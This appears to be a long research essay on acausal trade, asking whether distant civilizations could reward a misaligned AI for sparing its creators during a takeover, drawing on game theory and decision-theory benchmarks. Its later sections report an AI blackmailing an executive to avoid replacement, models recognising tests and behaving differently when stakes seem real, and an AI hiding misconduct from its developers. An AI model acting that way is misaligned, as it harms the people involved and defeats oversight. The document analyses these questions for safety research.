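Simulating a partner may reveal the move it will make, or only the probability of each move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob chooses a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a fixed fee to analyse the robot before the game. If the robot picks each move with probability one third, learning those probabilities doesn't help Alice, but learning the move itself lets her win every time.

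An AI could base its decision on a quantum event that no agent in another world can foresee. A distant agent that wants to reward the AI for sparing its creators could then learn only the probability that it will spare them. This needn't weaken the incentive if the AI values each additional planet equally. Suppose it spares its creators with probability 0.6. An agent that could see the outcome would give it ten planets 60% of the time, and an agent that could see only the probability could give it six planets every time, so the AI would get the same number on average.

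Being easy to simulate can be a disadvantage, even between partners who both want to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes someone who proposes a joint startup to a colleague and could also try to guess the colleague's password. If the proposer can't simulate the colleague, guessing is pointless and they collaborate. If simulation is easy, the proposer can find out the password and the collaboration breaks down, so both would prefer simulation to be prohibitively difficult. An AI might worry about its payers for a similar reason. A payer that can simulate it in enough detail to predict whether it spares can probably also work out the lowest price it would accept, and offer 1.01 planets instead of ten.

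### Rational players who never learn to predict

Economists have found games in which rational players can't learn to predict each other. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) considered players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them as they watch each other play, and always choose what seems best. He showed that in many games, if the players' beliefs are suitably diverse, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it wouldn't choose.

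*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple example using matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two pennies show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player is sure that the other tosses a biased coin in every round, and tries to learn the bias. The best response to a biased coin is to play one side for certain, so neither player is tossing a coin, although each remains sure that the other is. More generally, every strategy has an "evil twin", a strategy for the opponent that would make the original a clear mistake for any player who had learned to predict the twin. If a player's beliefs are broad enough to include the twin, the original strategy can't be optimal under those beliefs. Excluding the twin means assuming some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

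Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, the players win treats such as ice cream and milk shakes, and neither knows how much the other likes them. Suppose A wants to match and expects B to play tails. A then plays tails for certain. If B predicts this well, she plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

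Both players could predict well only if at least one of them chose at random, but a rational player does that only when heads and tails seem exactly equally good. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if her payoffs from the four possible outcomes balance at exactly that probability, and the chance of this is zero. At least one player therefore keeps making bad predictions forever, however patient the players are and however they learn.

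Foster and Young's main theorem applies only when the players' interests are almost directly opposed, every equilibrium involves choosing at random, and each player learns about the other only from observed actions. The bargain over the Earth meets none of these conditions. Both sides gain from it, the AI wants to be predictable, and neither side observes anything the other does. The paper's corollary for all finite games shows only that prediction fails with some positive probability when random errors of any size can change the payoffs. Such errors occasionally turn a friendly game into something like matching pennies.

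Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma either, because it excludes games in which one action is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) found that even in the games it covers, the theorem requires more than learning does, because players only have to be able to predict the moves that rational opponents would actually make. In many coordination games, a player can safely ignore an evil twin because the twin hurts itself as much as its victim, but in matching pennies the twin gains, so the problem remains.

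These results therefore give little reason to doubt that an AI and a payer could predict each other. They are more worrying for haggling over the price, where the two sides' interests are opposed and each wants to know the other's limit without revealing its own. Nachbar also sees a resemblance between his results and difficulties in one-shot games whose players use each other's decision procedures as inputs, so the lack of repeated play doesn't by itself remove the problem.

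Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may find regularities even when the players can't predict each other. In matching pennies, the players' long-run average behaviour can settle at the equilibrium even though someone is always wrong about the next move. This is mildly encouraging for distant agents offering a reward, because knowing how often AIs of some type spare their creators matters more to them than predicting any particular decision.

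### Beliefs that include each other

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses. Such beliefs are hard to find because, if each player considers every strategy in some set, the best response tends to be more complicated than anything in the set.

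Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a set of policies that contains its own best responses. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle randomly answers yes half the time and no half the time. Each output then has a probability of one half, and neither answer counts as false. Agents with such an oracle can therefore hold accurate beliefs about the probabilities of each other's actions without simulating each other endlessly.

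They showed that agents of this kind, if they explore in a suitable way, come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. They described their solution as purely theoretical, although computers can approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a much wider range of games, including ones whose rules the players don't know. The players' strategies are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can keep improving its guess and will eventually settle on the right answer, but can't confirm that it has finished.

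The convergence results depend on players watching each other over many rounds, so they don't apply to distant worlds. A set of mutually accurate beliefs still exists, because its existence doesn't depend on observation. This is a good reason to think that two superintelligences can predict each other without contradiction.

But accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike warns that agents who converge to an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may betray each other forever, since constant mutual betrayal is also an equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium. An AI and a payer that treat each other's choices as fixed could predict each other perfectly and still make no deal.

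### From a known program to a distribution

The programs that cooperate in one-shot games are all given their partner's code. A distant agent doesn't have the code of an AI in another world, and an AI that has just taken over certainly doesn't have the code of the distant agents that might reward it. Each has at most a probability distribution over the programs the other might be running. The program equilibrium theorems described above don't cover this case, so what follows is inference from them.

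Matching texts fails completely. Proof does a little better, because Critch's theorem needs only that both programs be fair and have high enough limits. A payer might be able to prove that all the AIs in some class would cooperate with all the payers in another, without knowing which pair is real. But every member of the class would have to be fair, and a payer is more likely to conclude that perhaps nine in ten are. Barasz and colleagues left open what happens when programs reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

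Simulation is easier to adapt, since an agent can draw a partner from its distribution and run that. Oesterheld's program copes badly with this change, however. Suppose that each time it simulates a partner it draws one at random, and that some share u of the possible partners never cooperate. The rest use the same program. One of these then cooperates with probability p, where

p = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − u) × p

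If one partner in ten never cooperates, p falls from 100% to 34%. The chain has many levels, and a single uncooperative partner at any of them makes every program above it betray. A larger chance of cooperating outright shortens the chain and reduces the damage:

| Share of partners that never cooperate | Cooperation with a 5% outright chance | Cooperation with a 50% outright chance |
|---|---|---|
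| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 67% |

But a payer with a 50% chance of paying outright also pays half of the AIs it knows to be killers. If it offers ten planets for one, the AI still has a wide margin, since raising its chance of payment by even 0.5 is worth five planets. The payer would have to value sparing very highly to accept wasting so much on killers.

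A better solution seems to be for the AI to simulate how payers would treat two very simple programs, one that always spares and one that always kills, rather than how they would respond to the AI itself. A payer can predict either program immediately, because neither program predicts anybody. The AI can run a thousand possible payers against both programs and spare its creators if the difference in payment is large enough. A payer that simulates the AI has to run all of this too, but the calculation ends after a few levels and errors don't build up along a chain. If half the payers never pay and the other half always reward sparing, the difference is 0.5 and the AI spares every time.

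This works only if payers respond to what an AI does and not to its reasons, a property that Cooper and colleagues attribute to programs based on simulation. A payer like PrudentBot would refuse to reward a program that always spares its creators, because that program would have spared them without a reward. If most payers were like this, the AI would find no difference in reward between sparing its creators and killing them, and would kill them. Payers that want to save people therefore have a reason to reward unconditional sparing, even though they will sometimes pay for what they would have got free.

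Both sides also have to expect the same reward. If the distant agent offers two planets and the AI holds out for five, there is no deal, even if each predicts the other perfectly. Barasz and colleagues found that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems but provide no way to solve them. Stuart Armstrong, in *Acausal trade*, adds that agents disagree about what a fair division is, and that each such difficulty makes the network of traders smaller. He also considers partners that may not exist. An agent that cares only about what happens if it exists will give less to such a partner, and the partner will give less to it for the same reason. The distant agent can't negotiate with an AI it will never meet, but it can offer far more than most AIs would hold out for.

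## What a young AI can know about the agents who would reward it

An AI sacrifices the most by sparing humans during a takeover and just afterwards. The AI also has little computing power then, so a distant civilization can easily predict it, but it is bad at predicting that civilization. Programs like FairBot cooperate because each can work out what the other will do, whereas here only the distant civilization can do so.

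### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt raised this problem in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. When the AI decides whether to kill its creators, it may not be able to predict the agents who would reward it well enough for its choice to depend on what they actually do. Those agents, who can predict the AI, would notice this and see no reason to reward it, since it would spare or kill its creators regardless. The AI may expect them to reason like this, conclude that no one will reward it, and kill its creators.

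The payers therefore need a gap of their own. The AI has to be more likely to spare a population if they pay than if they don't. Suppose a payer predicts perfectly, offers ten planets, and would give up 1,000 planets to save a population in another world. If AIs spare the population 30% of the time when payers pay and would spare it 29% of the time otherwise, paying saves one population in a hundred. That is worth ten planets on average and uses up three, since the payer hands over its ten planets only when the AI spares the population. If AIs would spare it 29.9% of the time without payment, paying is worth one planet and still uses up three, so the payer does better to keep its planets.

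So a young AI's predictions can be poor, as long as they are related to what payers do. They might be related even if the AI never simulates anyone. It has read a lot of human writing, and some of the payers would descend from people much like those who wrote it. If those people care enough about strangers in other worlds to give up planets for them, the AI may be able to tell, much as Demski's driver can judge a hitchhiker by his face.

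### Promises the AI can read

Greenblatt thought a well-specified binding commitment from humanity might be enough, because the AI would then only have to understand a promise. However, the humans who lose control of an AI can't reward it. Their promise is useful only as evidence that people in branches where humans kept control have made the same promise and will honor it. Greenblatt added that those branches, or aliens, would have to make the commitment too.

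Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give a future AI this kind of evidence. He wanted to commit himself because he feared that a million years after surviving, he would no longer see why he should give up ten good planets. One commenter replied that nothing anyone does today can bind people that far in the future, just as a child can't bind their adult self to spend everything on comic books. Matolcsi answered that a child who solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of their adult fortune would probably keep the promise.

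Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, wasn't convinced. A hundred-millionth seems trivial to us because extra money matters less as people get richer. Future people who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value may not have such diminishing returns, so they could regard the same fraction as a serious loss. A young AI would have to settle this question about human psychology from roughly the same evidence that Matolcsi and Dai had.

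A young AI might not even try to learn about the agents who would reward it. One commenter expected an AI that found a promise of reward in its training data to mostly ignore it, since "there is a lot of nonsense out there". Others warned against firm promises because acausal trade might expose those who make them to blackmail. Matolcsi made a weaker commitment that, if he lives to see humanity succeed, he will remember how frightening the present was, argue for the scheme, and spend a significant share of his resources on it if necessary, unless a serious new objection turns up.

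A promise with that many conditions is weaker evidence than a binding one, but it still seems worth making. Greenblatt thought just stating a likely payment policy would make the AI's prediction easier. A written statement also takes very little computing power to consider, both for a young AI and for anyone trying to predict its response.

### Reaching AIs that reason crudely

The simulations that Matolcsi would run for less sophisticated AIs seem to avoid the problem. Such an AI needs only a rough estimate of the chance that it is simulated, not a detailed model of the agents who would reward it. If the offer is ten planets for one, that chance has to be above 9% for the offer to be worth taking.

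But Greenblatt's objection applies here too. An AI in the original world can't check whether anyone elsewhere is running simulations. It bases its estimate on general arguments, and the estimate would be the same if every payer had decided not to run any. A payer who realises this could skip the simulations and keep its planets. The payer has a reason to go ahead only if the AI's estimate is connected with what payers do, perhaps because both depend on how civilizations like ours tend to think, or if the payer made a promise earlier and keeps its promises. Simulations therefore widen the range of AIs that might accept, but they don't solve the timing problem by themselves.

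An AI may also reason too crudely to care about a simulator's reward. Matolcsi imagines one that scoffs at giving up a tangible planet to please simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't carry out the complicated plot needed to take over the world, but admits that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously. Another commenter thought the whole approach assumes AIs will share our confusion about how to reason when we might be simulated. If the AI isn't confused, or is confused in a different way, human intuitions are a poor guide to what will persuade it.

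### Keeping the creators until later

An AI that can't yet judge the offer could put off the decision, since killing people is hard to reverse. One commenter suggested that it could leave humans alone until it could run powerful simulations of its own, and kill them then if the trade looked bad. But killing them then would gain it little because, as another commenter replied, most of the expected losses from keeping people alive come earlier.

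Storing people would take far fewer resources. The AI could scan everyone's brain, kill them, and keep the scans or run them as uploads, which are copies of people's minds on a computer. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans only as uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and possibly less. If the reward is a millionth of a universe, as in Greenblatt's example, the AI should keep the uploads unless it thinks the chance that they will earn the reward is below one in a million. Matolcsi would give the AI two planets instead of ten for uploads living in a virtual world, provided their experiences were like those of physical people. If everyone offering a reward reduced it by the same proportion, the threshold would rise to one in 200,000. Even a young AI could rarely be that sure that nobody would reward it.

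Unfortunately, storing people as scans or uploads does not count as sparing them here. For the AI to leave people physically alive instead, it must expect the distant agents who reward it to care about the difference. Suppose sparing people delays the AI by a year, which loses it a hundred-millionth of its universe, and these agents give the full millionth for living people but only a fifth of that for uploads. Sparing people is then better for the AI than storing them if it thinks the chance that such agents exist is above 1 in 80. That threshold is much harder to meet than 1 in 200,000, though not hopeless.

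An impatient AI would be harder to persuade. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers an AI for which a month's delay would lose more than a millionth of the value at stake, so a reward of a millionth of a universe wouldn't make up for the delay. But according to the same post, most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about a prize that takes a long time to collect.

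Waiting helps an AI predict the agents who would reward it, but it also makes the AI harder for them to predict. Matolcsi's scheme therefore requires the AI to bind itself while it is young, so an AI that insists on thinking further first would not qualify for the reward. Binding itself may also be difficult, because the AI has to solve an alignment problem of its own to guarantee that its successors never harm humans. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs to solve that problem.

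In a discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai and Anthony DiGiovanni considered why a young AI would bind its later self. Dai found it puzzling that an agent who cares only about the one real world would want to overrule a later self with better information about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that better information also changes what the agent has to gain. Parfit's hitchhiker is better off not paying once he is at a cash machine in town, but in the desert he is better off if the driver predicts that he will pay. An AI that learns it is in the original world is like the hitchhiker in town, so if it wants the reward, it has a reason to bind itself before it finds out.

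### Who might pay, and for what

To judge the offer, the AI has to estimate how many agents would reward it and what they want. What they want may be easier to estimate. Matolcsi would give his ten planets for leaving people nicely alone, and ten more for improving the Earth in ways that he would later approve of and its inhabitants wouldn't much mind. He would mostly defer to what people in 2024 would have accepted. An AI might easily guess wrong about the improvements, but it could still earn the first ten planets.

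It is harder for the AI to estimate how many agents would reward it. If it decides that its makers never had a realistic chance of solving alignment, it will expect there to be few such agents descended from people like them. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could make this conclusion less reliable. Some simulations could contain humans who are even less coordinated than the real ones, so that an AI whose makers had no realistic chance would suspect that more competent humans exist outside. Others could have a much smaller universe than the real one, to suggest that the simulators are rich. The simulators could also tamper with the AI's calculations so that it underestimates humanity's chances, though he isn't sure that this would be ethical.

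Humanity's successors may not be the only agents who would reward a young AI. One commenter argued that if an AI should be kind to humans in case their descendants are simulating it, then people should stop being mean to crows. In some other history, crows might have evolved into a civilization that built a friendly AI and now rewards kindness to crows. The same goes for whales, elephants and Neanderthals.

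Matolcsi agreed that this is a slight extra reason to treat animals well, but thought the case was much weaker. Humans care little more about baboons than about hippos, so he doubted that clever crows would care much about their simpler relatives. Also, no crows living 50 million years ago feared losing a war with the primates and hoped that victorious crows elsewhere would protect them. By contrast, the humans who survive the arrival of advanced AI may well include people who remember fearing that it would kill their families.

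Another commenter made the problem more precise with the example of pseudosuchians, the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles and their extinct relatives. Suppose that, from the Triassic onward, these reptiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilization that aligned its AI. Humans might arise in only 5% of the resulting worlds, and both arise and align their AI in only 0.01%. The figures are invented, but they show how far another civilization could outbid humans. To persuade human-built AIs to give up one planet, humans who had aligned their AI would have to offer about 500 planets, while the reptiles would have to offer only a quarter of one.

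A young AI knows far more about humans than about a reptile civilization that never existed on its planet. If it has no idea whether the reptiles would reward it for sparing humans or for killing them, the two possibilities cancel, and it can decide based on the human offer alone. This is the best argument for Matolcsi's view that the AI will consider its creators' successors first. But suppose both civilizations offered a thousand planets to AIs built by humans. The human offer would be worth two planets to the AI, and the reptiles' offer about 4,000. If the AI thought the reptiles were more likely to reward killing than sparing by just one chance in 4,000, the human offer would no longer be worth accepting.

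This calculation assumes that the reptiles care what happens to humans at all. They might only want the AI to be kind to crocodiles, which it could do while sparing humans as well. However, the commenter saw no reason why an AI should stop at the rewarders it finds easiest to imagine, if a little more work could reveal others with far more resources. It might commit early to finding out what the most powerful group of rewarders wants and doing that. Matolcsi's answer therefore seems best suited to an AI that knows little and has to decide quickly, since one that expects to learn more has a reason not to promise the Earth to the first rewarder it thinks of.

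### Simulation as a test of conduct

Distant agents who simulate an AI to test its behaviour learn what it does in the original world only if the AI can't distinguish the simulation from that world or behaves the same way in both. An AI that recognises the simulation can spare its creators there and still kill them in the original world.

A simulation can influence an AI even if it is far from perfect. Suppose an AI kills its creators unless it recognises that it is in a simulation, and that it recognises a share d of the simulations it is in. Payers then reward it with probability d, whereas they always reward an AI that always spares its creators, so the prediction gap is 1 − d. If the AI never mistakes the original world for a simulation, an offer of ten planets for one at equal measure still makes sparing them worthwhile as long as d is below 0.9. CDT gives the same limit if there is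 one simulated AI for each real one. When an AI that recognises 90% of simulations sees nothing suspicious, the chance that it is simulated falls from one half to 1 in 11, which is exactly when a ten-planet reward stops being worthwhile.

Matolcsi's ban on testing for a simulation also covers building successors clever enough to detect one, starting to settle space on a large scale, and running computations meant to overload the simulators. The ban doesn't help if the AI notices a flaw without looking for one, but he thinks this is unlikely because the simulators control everything the AI senses and could even alter its thoughts. The AI also doesn't know how much computing power exists outside the simulation, or whether the physics there is the same.

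Language models can often recognise when humans are testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from evaluations and which from real use. Given a random evaluation and a random piece of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

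A model's behaviour can also change with what it believes about the situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they asked it to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. All the runs were tests, so the difference doesn't show how it would behave in a real company. Whatever made it suspect a test in some runs might also have made it more cautious.

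Both studies are more than a year old, and newer models may be better at spotting tests. But the first study provides little evidence about whether a young AI could recognise a simulation built by a mature civilization. The models looked for signs of artificial prompts, such as a tidy problem with an obvious right answer, and had seen plenty of real conversations to compare them with, whereas a simulated AI has never seen anything outside its simulation. In the extreme case, Matolcsi's simulators would use a real planet, where neither the people nor their requests would be artificial. The second study matters more for this debate because it suggests that an AI that recognises a test may behave differently when it thinks the stakes are real.

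A better decision theory won't necessarily make an AI behave the same way in simulations and in the original world. If the agents who would reward it judge it only by simulations that it can recognise, its actions in the original world don't affect their judgement, and even an updateless AI gains by killing its creators there. It has a reason to spare its creators in both places only if those agents can also predict, by reasoning or with a better simulation, what it does when it knows that nobody is testing it.

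### Deciding before modelling anyone

A young AI might choose not to think about the distant agents who would reward it before it decides. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. More generally, an agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in once it learns that another agent has made a commitment. Each such agent therefore wants to make its own commitments before it learns about the other's.

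This race depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, so the agents don't need to share a timeline or even a world. Kokotajlo argues that the pressure is especially strong in acausal trade because others are in effect reading the agent's thoughts. The agent can't bluff, so it has to make real commitments before it has thought for long.

Suppose an AI works out the policy of the agents who would reward it and finds that they will give at most 1.01 planets in exchange for one. It gains slightly by accepting, so it accepts. If it had decided before learning this to spare its creators only for five planets, agents who modelled it would have found that demand already fixed and might have met it. In that case, its ignorance would have helped it. But it would also have set its demand when it knew least about how much the agents could give. If it insists on 20 planets and they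 won't give more than 15, it gets nothing and its creators die.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal, would give. The other uses a different rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

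Kokotajlo argues that agents may have to commit before they are intelligent enough to foresee this problem. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits by committing sooner. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and he hopes that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment for this reason would be too foolish to do much harm.

An AI could also refuse to model other agents so that they can't influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by committing itself before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

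An AI that refuses to consider distant agents protects itself from their threats but also gives up their rewards. Matolcsi tries to make his offer safe to consider by ensuring that a simulated AI is better off for having been created, even if it refuses. Soares thinks the offer would still be a threat to some AIs. An AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies might prefer not to be simulated, and nobody would have a reason to simulate it if it were sure to refuse. A mature AI might be able to tell distant agents' offers from their threats. A young AI that can't may find it safest to ignore all distant agents, and agents who foresee this have no reason to offer it anything.

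## What can be predicted about whole classes of AIs

A civilization that can't work out what one particular AI will do may still know what most AIs of a certain kind would do. It could group AIs by a broad feature, such as their origin, the general form of their values or the decision theory they follow, and base its rewards on the group. This takes far less knowledge than reconstructing each AI. A young AI would also need to know less if it only had to guess what most of the civilizations offering rewards want.

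### Bostrom's three routes

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave three ways to predict what will motivate a superintelligence, even if humans can't follow its thinking. If its designers are competent enough to give it a lasting goal of their choice, it will pursue that goal. If somebody makes it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives. And even if nobody knows its final goal, it will probably want things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental values.

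Distant agents can predict an AI's goals from its designers' intentions only if the designers succeeded. A misaligned AI is one whose designers failed, so this method works mainly for AIs that don't need a reward. Inheritance of human motives is not a much better guide. Bostrom warned that copying a brain, or enhancing the copy afterwards, could easily corrupt its motives, and today's leading AIs have a much looser connection to human minds, since they learn from human writing. Matolcsi's guess that such AIs will have strong preferences about people relies on a weak form of inheritance.

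Payers therefore have to rely mostly on convergent instrumental values. These predictions improve as the AI becomes more intelligent, since a cleverer agent is more likely to notice what would help it. An AI that can build self-copying probes can settle much of the reachable universe by launching a single successful one. Gaining more resources then takes so little effort that even a slight use for them is reason enough. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about its home planet but still wants the rest of the universe, to build computers that plan the best use of the planet and defences that guard it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on using resources forever to check that it had made 32. Humans are made of usable matter and could also be a threat, so a payer should expect nearly every class of AI to kill its creators if the AI expects no reward.

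The same reasoning predicts that an AI will spare humans if doing so brings it more of what it wants. Bostrom wrote that an AI calculating the digits of pi might behave well as long as this produced more digits, and would kill humans as soon as that produced more. But he cautioned that knowing an AI's convergent values isn't enough to predict its specific actions. He also thought that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates an AI's reasons for acting in ways nobody fully understood.

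Not everyone accepts that these values are convergent. One critic argued that an AI with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. A reader replied that the critic's models didn't include any actions resembling the ones Bostrom had in mind. Random desires also seem a poor guide to AIs that developers train to complete long, difficult projects, where resources usually help.

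### Features that decide whether a reward can work

Whether a reward from a distant agent can influence an AI depends on five features that the agent might be able to predict without knowing the AI's exact goal.

| Feature | Easier to reward | Harder to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to resources | Always wants more | Has enough once it controls its own world |
| Patience | Values the far future almost as much as the present | Cares mainly about the next few months, or about one task |
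| Concern for other worlds | Wants paperclips wherever they are | Wants paperclips only in its own world |
| Decision theory | EDT, FDT or UDT | CDT, if it is sure that nobody is simulating it |
| Response to unseen incentives | Acts on arguments about agents it will never observe | Ignores such arguments |

A distant agent can't learn much about whether an AI always wants more, cares about places beyond its home planet, or is patient by predicting that it will conquer its universe. An AI that always wants more will do this, but so will Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips and an AI that cares only about its home planet. An impatient AI can do it too. If an AI discounts the future at a constant rate, a probe launched in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources the launch will use, so it keeps expanding. The conduct that is easiest to predict is therefore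 nearly useless for deciding which AIs to reward. A distant agent would have to look at how the AIs arose, or offer simulated AIs choices that separate these features, such as one planet now or ten in a century.

AIs that are easily satisfied could be common. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses a hypothetical AI called Alex, which wants reward, approval and continued existence, all of which take few resources to provide. When Alex breaks rules to get them, its developers sometimes catch it and train against the misconduct they found. This can produce an AI that hides its misconduct better, or waits longer, and eventually takes over. If training on human feedback tends to produce such AIs everywhere, distant agents could predict the whole class and, as Matolcsi suggests, offer it guaranteed survival instead of planets.

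Even slight impatience can prevent a distant agent from influencing an AI with a reward. At equal measure, and even with perfect predictions, Matolcsi's reward of one ten-millionth of a universe makes up for a year's delay only if the AI's discount rate is below about one ten-millionth a year. The agent must also guess how such an AI would discount a reward in a world that has no common timeline with its own.

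Some AIs might have much shorter horizons. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one type that wants only a high reward on its current training episode and another that wants only the reward that training will credit to its current action. Neither would value being given planets, although a simulator that controlled the episode's score could still influence them. According to the post, these are idealized cases and real AIs will probably have less clear-cut motives, which would make the class harder for a distant agent to define.

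Whether an AI cares about other universes is probably the hardest of these features to infer from its training. Nothing in another universe affects an AI's score, so an AI that wants paperclips everywhere and one that wants them only in its own universe look the same in training. The unrestricted goal is simpler to state, which is some reason to expect it. But developers reward AIs for results they can check, and an AI could just as well learn to care only about such results.

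Bostrom's point about AIs that suspect they are in a simulation is one reason to expect intelligent AIs to respond to agents they can't observe, which an AI might not do even if it cares about other worlds. He thought this suspicion could give AIs with very different goals similar reasons to act, depending on who they think is running the simulation. If so, responding to unseen incentives is a convergent instrumental value, and distant agents could expect it from the more intelligent AIs without knowing their goals. But they couldn't predict from this alone which simulators the AIs would try to please.

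### What present models do

There is more evidence about decision theory. In 2024 Oesterheld and his co-authors released a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers (for example, what EDT would recommend) and 130 about attitudes (for example, whether a model would take one box).

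Models already understand decision theories well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, where guessing would score 40%. A future AI is therefore unlikely to kill its creators merely because it doesn't understand evidential decision theory (EDT).

More capable models also tend to reject CDT. Across all the models tested on the benchmark, the correlation between a model's score on the 407 questions and its preference for EDT's answers over CDT's was 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. EDT and FDT agree on most of the attitude questions, so this result doesn't show which of the two the models prefer, but models that are asked directly usually prefer FDT or UDT. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts.

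*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also used the smoking lesion problem to tell the theories apart. In this problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. Under a simple version of EDT, the agent should not smoke, because choosing to smoke is a sign of having the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, it should smoke. Seven leading models from early 2026 all took one box in Newcomb's problem and usually chose to smoke in the lesion problem. That combination fits FDT, or a more careful version of EDT in which an agent that already notices its craving learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice.

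Nobody knows why the more capable models reject CDT, but the reason affects which other AIs a distant agent can expect to reject it. If clear thinking leads to EDT or FDT, the agent can expect superintelligences built by aliens to reject CDT too. But some researchers suspect that the models picked up the preference from LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place, and that other companies then trained their models on Claude's answers. In that case, the agent could expect the preference only in AIs from worlds with a similar forum. Deference to philosophers may also affect the models' answers. In one test, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked normally, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

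Even a model that usually follows a decision theory doesn't follow it everywhere. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving aside some that were poor tests of attitude. On 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so the model wasn't simply choosing FDT instead. One question resembled the smoking problem, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although by Cooper's account both FDT and the more careful version of EDT recommend smoking.

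AIs may also act differently from the attitudes they state. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), AI agents built on language models typically betrayed each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but telling them that the other player was similar could lead them to cooperate. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some models act on a link between their own choice and another agent's. However, the experimenters supplied the information about similarity. An AI deciding what to do with its creators would have to judge for itself how closely its choice is linked to the predictions of a civilization with a different history and different goals.

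### Does selection favour acausal reasoning?

AIs that follow CDT may not always lose to their rivals, which makes it harder to predict which decision theory AIs will follow. Yudkowsky and Soares often point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave richer. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replied that this doesn't show which agents will come to hold the most resources. An agent that follows CDT can get the same benefits by committing in advance to taking one box, or to cooperating with programs that read its code. He argues that competition favours agents that others treat well after observing them, but not necessarily agents that act as if they could influence others who never observe them.

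A commenter tested this with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so even an agent that follows CDT would commit to it. The commenter concluded that competition favours agents that behave as FDT recommends. DiGiovanni answered that an agent that had no chance to commit before facing the request only loses $100 by paying. He granted that FDT or something like it may be the simplest rule that covers the cases where committing helps, but he expected competition to work against it wherever following it leaves an agent worse off.

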